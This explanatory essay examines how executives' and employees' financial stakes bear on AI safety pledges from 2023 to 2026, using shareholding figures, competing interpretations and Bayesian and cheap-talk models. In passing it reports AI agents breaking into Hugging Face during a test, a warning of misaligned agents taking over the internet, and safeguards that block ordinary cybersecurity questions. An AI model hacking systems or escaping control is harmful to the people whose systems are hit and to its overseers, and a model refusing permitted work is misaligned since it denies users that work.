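# Conflicts of interest in AI safety pledges signed by companies that profit from AI

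## The pledges, their signers and what the signers stand to gain

Frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 their leaders and staff have signed a series of public statements about the dangers of their own products. In some they warn of catastrophe, and in others they ask governments for regulation or promise to behave safely. Many of the signers own shares in their companies or expect to receive some. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq after the largest listing on record. Eleven days later its chief executive published a proposal for laws that would slow the whole industry, including Anthropic. Such statements repeatedly raise the question of how much the signers' shares should count against their credibility.

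### Conflict of interest

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), by the Harvard political theorist Dennis Thompson, is about doctors and researchers with money in businesses that their judgement affects. It defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. In 2009 the US Institute of Medicine, an advisory body now called the National Academy of Medicine, published *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice*, which defines it instead as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence on professional judgement or actions.

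A conflict of interest describes a situation and proves nothing about the person in it. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties has a conflict even if she would have ruled the same way without them, and she steps aside because nobody in the courtroom can tell whether they would affect her ruling. Thompson made a similar argument about doctors: outsiders can rarely tell whether money swayed a decision, so the rules have to deal with the situation. The secondary interest is usually not improper in itself, but its weight matters. The Institute of Medicine counted the value of the secondary interest among the things that make a conflict more severe, which is a reason to look at the actual sums.

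The definition fits company executives imperfectly. A doctor's income is plainly secondary to the patient's welfare, but directors owe duties to shareholders, so protecting shareholders' financial interests is part of their job. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, citing the prospectus, reports that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh investors' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose. But when an executive signs a public statement about how dangerous AI is, the relevant duty is to be candid, and the share price is clearly a secondary interest.

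### Warnings, requests and commitments

A signed statement can contain a warning, a request for regulation or a commitment. A warning is a claim that AI is dangerous, and its truth doesn't depend on who signs it. A request for regulation may help or harm the signer's business. A commitment is a promise about the signer's own conduct, which the signer may keep or break. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made all three in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He called on governments to make every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. He also committed Anthropic to admitting them at once, whatever its rivals did.

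A signer's financial interests can affect their reasons for giving a warning, but not the size of the danger. Those interests may favor speaking or staying silent, since talk of catastrophe may make a product sound immensely powerful, but may also frighten customers and attract regulators. Evidence from other sources can help measure the danger.

When signers request a rule, they may be sincere and still stand to gain from it. An executive may honestly believe that all developers should pay for audits and also run one of the few companies that can easily afford them. It is therefore more useful to ask who would bear the cost of the rule, which a reader can investigate without knowing anyone's motives.

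A company gives up almost nothing when it signs a pledge. Its financial interest starts to matter later, when it has a finished model ready to sell and keeping the pledge would delay or prevent the sale. Even a company that signed in good faith may break the pledge then.

### Nine documents

| Date | Document | Signers | Content | Kind and legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk, published by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit | More than 350 researchers and executives at launch, among them Sam Altman (OpenAI), Amodei and Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should rank with preventing pandemics and nuclear war | Warning; no legal force |
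| 21 July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; others later | Test models before release, guard them against theft, share information about risks, label AI-made content | Commitment; voluntary |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit | 16 companies at first, including the seven above | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds; hold back any model whose risks cannot stay below them | Commitment; voluntary |
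| 28 July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | 1,134 employees of AI companies on the first day | The US government should support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development | Warning and request; no legal force |
| 12 September 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Amodei | Slow the growth of AI capabilities in three steps, beginning with embedded evaluators | Warning, request and one commitment; voluntary |
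| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI, with President Trump | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Commitment; voluntary |
| 30 November 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Amodei | Five principles for a law on frontier AI | Mainly a request, with some voluntary steps |
| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI memo | Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman | Shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with proof of safeguards before each new threshold | Warning and request; no legal force |
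| 30 November 2026 | Post by the chair of Google DeepMind | Hassabis | Supports the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI | Request; no legal force |

None of these pledges is a statute or a contract. The closest thing to a legal sanction is the US Federal Trade Commission's power to act against deceptive business practices, which could in principle cover a broken public promise. On paper, the companies promised the most at Seoul, where they agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds in their own frameworks. The September 2026 accord is weaker. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord has little more than moral force, and Trump called it "morally binding",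 according to NDTV Profit (September 2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*.

More people from inside the industry signed *Pacing the Frontier* than signed any of the others. The signers said that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. Their request to the US government did not call for a slowdown now, and they promised nothing on behalf of themselves or their employers.

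*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), copies the public list of signatories from the day it appeared. The list then had 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 anonymous. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. Outsiders can look up the named signers. For the anonymous ones, the list shows only an employer, and readers must rely on the organisers' check that these people work there. Anonymity removes personal credit as a motive for signing, but it doesn't change the signers' financial interest.

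Of the 1,134 signers, 533 were Anthropic employees, 330 worked at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The differences are wider as a share of staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count from that first evening, when 9.8% of Anthropic's workforce had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. These percentages are rough because the headcounts came from LinkedIn. Senior people were far more likely to sign than the average employee. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta are both on the list, as are Amodei and several of his co-founders. A recruiter and some sales staff appear further down.

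Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly endorsed the staff letter, and Altman has said that OpenAI helped shape its wording, so an employee of either company risked little by signing. The letter is therefore good evidence of what the two companies were content for their employees to say, but weaker evidence of what those employees would say against their employer's wishes.

Four days earlier, a different coalition led by Microsoft had published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a defence of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It was signed by 235 companies, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI, as Willison records. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs models, open or closed. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign and published its own position. The signatures fairly closely matched what the companies sell, though OpenAI signed despite also selling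 mostly closed models.

The three statements of 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, came out within hours of one another but differ a good deal in weight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) listed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors) and a controlled pace for the frontier as a whole. According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), his speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested giving the government power to block training runs and releases. Altman and Brockman argued for limits at successive levels of capability, saying that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding.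 Hassabis backed another man's proposal in a social media post, which hardly amounts to a Google DeepMind policy, and said that he looked forward to working with governments.

### What the signers own

By the time of the July letter, two of the companies had taken the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI announced the same a week later. Six of the nine documents date from after these filings.

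Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November. The company and its founders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, and a private placement at the same price raised another $26 billion, according to filings reported in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). At that price, the existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. The "fully diluted" value of $1.5 trillion also counts stock options and other stock that its owners have not yet received. The shares closed at about $97 on the first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

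Anthropic's seven founders have nearly equal stakes. The amended prospectus lists between 241 and 245 million shares for each of them, worth about $20 billion at the listing price, in a table that Financial Express reprints. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* reports that Amodei's figure includes 4.6 million shares that he votes on behalf of others. Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, for about $280 million, and kept more than 98% of their holding. Together the seven sold 23,648,646 shares, which is exactly the total sold by existing owners in the company statement that NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) quotes, so no other insider sold in the offering. The founders' remaining shares gained roughly $3.4 billion apiece on the first day.

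The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledges are not binding, as Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* points out. If the founders honour them in full, each would still keep about $4 billion at the listing price, a very large secondary interest. A founder who plans to give the other $16 billion to a cause also has a reason to want the shares to rise, so the pledge changes how the money would be used more than it changes the incentive.

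Outside shareholders have little power to push the founders towards profit. The seven founders jointly own a company that holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board. Anthropic told investors that this structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The founders are free to put safety ahead of the share price, but their own fortunes would be at stake if they did.

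The figures for the rest of the staff are less certain. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), a blog post, lists 1.77 billion shares in employee options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and another 1.07 billion in unvested stock. A blog is a weak source for such numbers, but its share counts are consistent with the $1.5 trillion that the news agencies reported. By these counts, the options were worth about $142 billion more than their cost at the listing price, and the unvested stock was worth about $89 billion. Anthropic had some 5,300 employees at the end of September. If all the unvested stock belonged to them, they would hold an average of about $17 million each, though the real distribution is surely very uneven.

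Vesting matters as much as the amount of stock. Stock that vests becomes the employee's property in stages, and someone who leaves early forfeits the rest. An employee with unvested stock therefore has reason to care about the share price and to stay on good terms with the company. Before the listing, staff had few chances to turn shares into cash. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that a 2025 buyback let people with at least two years at Anthropic sell up to a fifth of their holdings, with a cap of $2 million each. The buyback valued the company at $61.5 billion. By May 2026 private investors valued it at $965 billion, so anyone who had kept their shares had much more to lose when the letter circulated in July.

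Anthropic's own interest lies in growth. Its annualized revenue for October 2026 was about $81 billion, while its purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion, or eleven times as much. Roughly half of that is due by 2030, and it would be harder to pay if the industry slowed down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi concludes that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Yet five weeks after the prospectus came out, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on that process. According to the same reading, Anthropic offers embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only together with the rest of the industry, which matches what Amodei said publicly in September.

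Some companies also own shares in other AI companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, owns nearly 10% of Anthropic on a fully diluted basis and Amazon owns close to 11%, holdings worth about $149 billion and $159 billion at the listing price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services. Google therefore signed the September accord as an AI developer, a part-owner of a competitor and that competitor's supplier. Another signatory, xAI, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in its own listing in June.

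OpenAI remains private and its draft prospectus is confidential, so no public filing shows its executives' holdings. Altman told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in the company. In August 2026 the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027" but left open an earlier date (Financial Express, 2026, *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*). On 12 September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview, giving the remaining work on safety as one reason (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, Fortune). His statement ruled out the earlier date but did not otherwise change the timetable Friar had given staff.

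OpenAI, which had raised $122 billion in March, kept seeking investment. In October two people told Reuters that it was hurrying to secure investors' commitments before Anthropic's listing. The Paypers reported that it was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money. One of the Reuters sources said that OpenAI had put its annualised revenue at $50 billion and expected $70 billion by year-end. OpenAI declined to comment.

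Of the three companies, Anthropic had the highest share of employees sign the July letter and Google had the lowest. Anthropic employees' wealth is typically tied to a single AI business, while Google's parent earns most of its money from advertising. The signing rates are therefore consistent with self-interest, but they could also reflect whom each company hires. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practice, and a company that hires people who worry about AI will produce more signatures on a letter expressing that worry, whatever its shares are worth.

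## Three views of why AI companies sign

Some commentators think AI companies sign safety pledges because doing so serves their business. Others think the signers mean what they say. A third group thinks the signers' motives hardly matter, because nobody with money at stake should police themselves. These camps don't follow the usual political lines. Some of the companies' harshest accusers are conservatives who oppose regulation, and others are activists who want far more of it.

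### The statements serve the companies

The cynics' case runs roughly like this:

1. To understand what powerful people do, look first at what they stand to gain. AI executives and their investors stand to gain billions.
2. A public warning can bring in money. It can advertise the product's power, draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, justify rules that rivals cannot afford, or reassure investors before a stock-market listing.
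3. The executives who say that AI might kill everyone go on building and selling it.
4. Therefore the statements are business strategy, and the public should treat them that way.

*Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Hot Air, 2026), a post on a conservative blog, makes an argument of nearly this form. It notes that Amodei, whose company had just gone public, wants a particular kind of regulation and not an end to AI development. The second premise combines four charges that should be considered separately.

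Critics were already calling the warnings advertising in 2023. When the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction that May, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The idea is that software capable of wiping out humanity must also be capable of doing useful work for a business. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called the statement a form of bluffing, though he told the magazine that most of the signers meant well. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* repeats the charge in 2026, arguing that boosters and doomers both proclaim the technology's awesome power and that the industry now seems to believe its own myth. On that reading, the companies' warnings can be sincere and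 still promote their products.

Baker also complained that talk of extinction distracts the public and regulators from exploited labour, stolen data and the resources that AI consumes. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said much the same to the Associated Press in September 2026, citing military AI, which already kills people, as one neglected issue. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had answered this criticism in 2023, saying it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to look only at them.

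The record only partly supports the charge of distraction. Amodei's three steps from September do nothing about data centres, surveillance or war. But Shoker says the companies would also like to avoid the subject of hacking by AI agents, and Amodei gave such a hack as one of his two reasons for slowing down. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and himself fears human extinction, thinks the companies' talk distracts in another way, by dissipating political will that could have produced real restrictions.

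David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, accuses the companies of seeking rules that shut out rivals. He calls the push for oversight a classic attempt at regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry or its largest firms. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that he and the investor Bill Gurley have also pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the fullest version of the argument. It argues that only rich incumbents could afford to comply, that cheap open-weight models would suffer, and that a truce would let the leaders cut their spending without fear that a more ambitious rival would overtake them.

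The accusers have interests as well. Tyler Johnston argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons to keep AI unregulated have done much to spread the claim that AI safety is a paid influence campaign. This doesn't refute Sacks, but readers who discount Amodei's views because of his shares should also discount those of some of his opponents, and then read the proposed rules for themselves.

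The last charge concerns timing. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment data firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors before the listings and to prepare for a political shift at the November midterm elections. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been asking for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models. Amodei asked the US Senate for a testing and auditing regime in 2023, more than three years before the listing. The listing therefore cannot explain why he holds the position, though it might explain why he argued for it so loudly in September 2026. It explains the November essay less well, because investors had already paid by then, although Amodei still had a financial interest in his own shares.

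The four charges are difficult to make together because they require the same statement to have incompatible effects. A company that wants rules to keep out its rivals needs Congress to act, but one that wants to distract the public or use up political will needs Congress to do very little. The warning works best as advertising if customers notice the claim that AI is powerful and ignore the claim that it is dangerous, yet it works as lobbying only if lawmakers believe in the danger. Investors who buy into a listing want growth, and a company that calls for a slowdown offers them less.

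The cynics' explanation of the spending has a similar problem. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes a suspicion that the leaders want to slow the race because it costs too much and nobody can win it. It would be strange for them to hint at that while selling shares in companies that are racing. It would also have come late for Anthropic, which has already committed to years of heavy spending on computing.

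Cynics can reasonably reply that a company speaks to customers, lawmakers and investors separately, that its needs change from month to month, and that its statements are self-serving if even one of the charges is true. But the critic then has to choose one charge, and can no longer count every statement the companies make as further proof.

### The warnings are sincere

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published the best-known defence of the signers in October 2026. He named the charges of hype, distraction and capture and said that all of them were clearly false:

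1. AI experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried as the experts inside them. If money produced the worry, the outsiders would be calmer.
2. The leaders who warn of disaster today gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and in some cases before they worked in the industry.
3. A plot to enrich a company by announcing that its product may kill everyone would be incredibly dumb.
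4. Therefore the leaders are saying what they believe.

Outsiders' agreement with the warning matters because owning shares cannot explain it. Alexander cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, and lists people who left AI companies and gave up money to speak freely. One of them, Kokotajlo, refused to sign a non-disparagement clause although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. All this is better evidence for the warning than for the sincerity of the executives who repeat it, because a cynical executive could exploit a true warning as easily as a false one.

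The early statements are better evidence of honesty. Amodei was debating the risks of superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in technology, and Altman called it probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival ten months before he started OpenAI. Neither man can have invented the belief to support a share sale more than a decade later. They may still have since shaped their policy proposals to suit their companies. In his 2015 text, Altman already hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and someone who then founds an AI company probably counts himself among the good guys.

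In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger thezvi adds an argument based on how the companies treat their staff. Current employees rarely speak publicly about extinction, he writes, because their employers' culture discourages it and they sometimes lack permission, especially at Anthropic. Some of the most worried resign so they can talk. A company that wanted to spread fear would presumably let them speak. But the same behaviour fits a company that wants to control its message, and Anthropic and OpenAI did endorse the staff letter of July.

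Some writers believe the signers are sincere but don't accept their plans. Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, considers Amodei mostly honest but finds serious flaws in his plan. He argues that a chief executive whose company must satisfy investors can still care about other things, and that trying to steer governments towards his preferred rules doesn't make Amodei a liar.

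### Would it pay to say that a product may kill people?

Alexander's claim that the plot would be dumb depends on how people respond to the warning, and there is some evidence on that.

A company can show customers that its model is powerful by publishing test results or letting them try it, without mentioning extinction. Businesses want the software they buy to follow instructions, so a warning that AI agents may escape control describes a defect. Caution can also directly reduce sales. The American Conservative reports that Hugging Face could not use Anthropic's models to analyse the July attack because their safeguards block many questions about cybersecurity, so it used GLM, an open-weight Chinese model. Anthropic's revenue kept growing despite the warnings of catastrophe, so they can't have frightened off many customers, but the growth is not evidence that they attracted any.

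Investors reacted badly, at least at first. Four leading companies endorsed a possible pause over the weekend of 12 September, and global markets dipped that Monday. Olson attributes the dip to the suggestion of a slowdown. Olson also wrote that week that observers expected Anthropic to seek $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. Two months later it raised about that much, but at $1.5 trillion. The gap is hard to reconcile with the theory that the warnings were meant to raise the valuation, though it doesn't show that they lowered it, because press forecasts are rough and many things can change a valuation in two months.

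The effect on lawmakers is even riskier for the companies. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules existed. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. An executive who frightens the public to get a mild law may end up with a harsh one. The executive's company may also struggle to convince a court that nobody could have foreseen a disaster it had publicly predicted.

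So Alexander is right about the crude version of the charge, because telling people that your own product may kill them is a poor sales pitch. But the companies usually say that the technology may kill people and that they are the ones handling it carefully, which can be profitable. Rolfes thinks it makes the largest companies look like the safest bet for investors, and for suppliers such as Nvidia and Google. Amodei himself says it also attracts recruits. A reputation for caution is worth money whether or not the company deserves it, and Alexander's argument does not refute that. In September, the technology investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei was surely sincere, and that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term".

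### No interested party should police itself

If Baker is right, an investigation of the signers' hearts will not settle much. Others go further and say it is the wrong thing to investigate:

1. The signers may well believe every word they sign.
2. Honest people with a stake still tend to prefer rules that suit them, and to revise their promises once these get in the way.
3. An inspector is a real check only if someone other than the company can send him in and can punish what he finds.
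4. The companies' pledges let them define safety for themselves and carry no penalty for a breach.
5. Therefore the government should write the rules and enforce them, whoever the executives are.

This view applies Thompson's reasoning about doctors to a whole industry. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) argues for it most thoroughly, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He grants that Amodei, unlike Altman and Musk, has a conscience and believes what he writes. But he observes that every one of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, and he expects Amodei to revise them if they stop doing so. He also writes that Amodei "is not worried enough" about the danger "to delay going public", and Anthropic listed two months later.

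Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and enforces this with heavy fines. He thinks evaluators who are invited by the company and earn a fraction of its engineers' pay would be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company's fraud came to light.

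The White House Accord of 29 September was easy for this camp to criticize. According to Common Dreams (2026), it asks each company for four layers of control: monitoring of what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, internal teams that check the safeguards, outside auditors, and an independent board committee. Nautilus reports that Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the accord "deeply unimpressive" because companies may define safety on their own terms and face no stated consequences for a breach. It also reports that Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, noted that the text includes no definition of "alignment" or "robust internal controls" and no way to measure them. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of generative AI, summarized the accord as an agreement not to be regulated, an agreement to give the public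 no voice, and "Trust us". Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster".

Marcus also pointed out that the accord did not mention pacing, although four of the companies that signed it had endorsed a possible slowdown about two weeks earlier. Mark Zuckerberg called the document "a start", and according to its closing remarks, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. In his November essay, Amodei cited the accord as support for measures like embedded evaluators. The accord does support him on auditors, but not on the speed of development.

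Amodei agrees with these critics on more points than they usually admit. He wrote in September that regulation was the most effective way to slow the frontier, because it would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. In November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted by thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself is therefore too strong, but the critics have a better case when they ask which law he wants.

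In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that was already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise it after safety advocates protested. In his essay six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked for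 much more, including letting states go further than federal law in most areas.

The episode wore down goodwill toward Anthropic, including that of Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a group that works on AI law. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces his first reaction, which was that the draft was "pretty reasonable", if weaker than it should have been. He granted that even someone who took safety seriously might hesitate to give shutdown powers to a president who disliked a particular AI company. By 30 November he was much harsher. He praised Amodei's essay but said that Anthropic had used its influence to support exactly one federal bill, which attempted none of what the essay described. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes his suggestion that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic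 then say publicly whether it supports it, a response people could interpret without knowing what Amodei privately believes.

The weak point in the case for government rules is that the government may not adopt them. Trump has called the fear of human extinction from AI a "hoax" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Until a president and Congress agree on a law, the practical choice may be between voluntary checks and no checks. They could also pass a bad law. Alek Westover and Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, warn that approving models case by case, as Amodei proposes, could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

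### Facts on which the views part

Nobody can read the signers' minds, but each camp also relies on claims that outsiders can check.

- **Who else gives the warning?** If people with no shares are as worried as the shareholders, as Alexander says, money cannot be the main source of the worry. If the alarm is concentrated among people who profit from it, the cynics have a much stronger case.
- **Whom would the rules favour?** Sacks expects them to protect the leaders. A rule that applied only to the largest developers, and that cost them more than it cost anyone else, would count against him. The answer lies in the text of bills and in what the companies lobby for.
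- **What has signing cost?** Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Karpf sees a company that has put its commercial ambitions first.
- **Who checks?** Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's centre for testing AI models and now works at an evaluation laboratory, told the Associated Press that the meaning of "embedded evaluators" was still ambiguous. He asked whether they could investigate thoroughly without losing their independence. For Karpf's camp, this matters more than anything the executives feel.
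- **How did earlier industries behave?** Karpf writes that history has already shown how it turns out when an industry shapes its own regulation. Olson's reading is milder: self-regulation has worked in plenty of industries, but its record in technology is mixed.

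## How much to discount the word of an interested party

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 said that no company can easily slow down alone. A company that pauses may lose customers to rivals that carry on, and a reader can check this argument without knowing who made it. The signers also said that AI companies may be close to automating AI research. That claim is mostly testimony, because the evidence for it is inside the companies and outsiders have to rely on the signers' word.

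Rejecting an argument because of its source is the genetic fallacy. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, whether or not its author owns shares in an AI company. Testimony is different because believing it requires assuming that the speaker is reliable. A driver who takes a mechanic's word that her brakes are worn out assumes that he knows about brakes and isn't just trying to sell her new ones. If she learns that he earns a commission on brakes, she is right to trust him less.

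An interested party's argument calls for some suspicion because people who want to persuade tend to pick the facts that help them. A reader may confirm every premise and still miss what the author left out. The author's stake is a good reason to look for missing facts, but if none turn up, the argument stands.

The blogger thezvi takes the July letter as proof that many employees of the main laboratories expect automated AI research to speed up soon. The signatures support that claim well because it is about what the signers believe. They are weaker evidence that the forecast is right, and even weaker evidence of what the signers want done about it. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that he had talked to many of the signers and that they did not want a pause.

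### The discount in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the discount:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(warning if danger) / P(warning if no danger)

The prior odds are how likely the reader thought the danger was before the warning, and the posterior odds are how likely the reader thinks it is afterwards. The fraction is the probability that the speaker would give this warning if the danger were real, divided by the probability that he would give it if the danger were not real. A financial stake in alarm raises the second probability.

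A reader might start by thinking there is a 20% chance of danger, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A speaker with no stake would warn her 90% of the time if there were a danger and 10% of the time if there were none. A warning is then 9 times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing one raises her odds to 2.25 and her probability to 69%. If the speaker owned shares that gain from alarm, and would also warn her 60% of the time when there was no danger, the ratio would drop to 1.5. The same warning would then raise her odds only to 0.375, or a probability of 27%. These figures are invented, like all the others in the table.

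| Speaker | P(warning if danger) | P(warning if no danger) | Ratio | Reader's belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 69% |
| Gains from alarm | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Equally likely to be either of the above | 0.9 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 39% |
| Would warn just as often either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 20% |
| Loses from alarm | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 86% |

If AI companies would be just as likely to warn that AI is dangerous whether or not it is, their warning is not evidence either way. A reader who already thought there was a 20% chance that AI is dangerous has no reason to change that estimate. She could take the warning as evidence that AI is safe only if she believed that companies are more likely to give it when it is false.

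A speaker who loses money by causing alarm will often keep quiet about a real danger, so when he does warn of one, his warning is stronger evidence than a neutral person's. Much of the dispute between the cynics and Alexander is about whether AI executives gain or lose from alarm.

The ratios for several speakers can be multiplied only if the speakers' errors are unrelated. Ten independent warnings, each with the weak ratio of 1.5, would together raise the reader's probability from 20% to about 94%. But the Anthropic employees who signed the July letter work for the same company, see much of the same internal evidence and mostly have a stake in the same shares, so the hundredth signature adds far less than the first.

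### Cheap talk

The calculation above treats the speaker's habits as fixed, but a speaker who expects a discount may change what he says, and his audience may then adjust again. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out where this process ends when the message is cheap talk, meaning that sending it takes no money or effort and binds nobody.

In the simplest version of their model, a sender knows how serious a danger is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. A receiver, say a government, doesn't know the value and must choose how strict to be on the same scale. The government wants strictness to match the danger, and its loss is the square of the gap between them. The sender wants strictness to exceed the danger by a fixed amount b, his bias, and his loss is the square of the gap from that target. Both sides know b.

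Reports from a biased sender cannot stay both precise and honest. If the government took reports at face value, a sender with a bias of 0.1 who saw a danger of 0.5 would report 0.6. Once the government learned to subtract 0.1, he would report 0.7, and so on until the numbers meant nothing.

The sender can still be honest if his messages are vague. Suppose he reveals only which band of the scale the danger falls in, and the government then chooses the middle of that band. He will report honestly if, at each boundary between two bands, he is indifferent between the two messages. At a boundary his preferred strictness is the boundary plus b, and this must lie halfway between the midpoints of the bands on either side, so each band has to be longer than the one below it by 4b. With N bands, the lowest of length d, the lengths add up to Nd + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since d must be positive,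 N different messages are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. Dean (2017) derives the same limit in different notation in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*.

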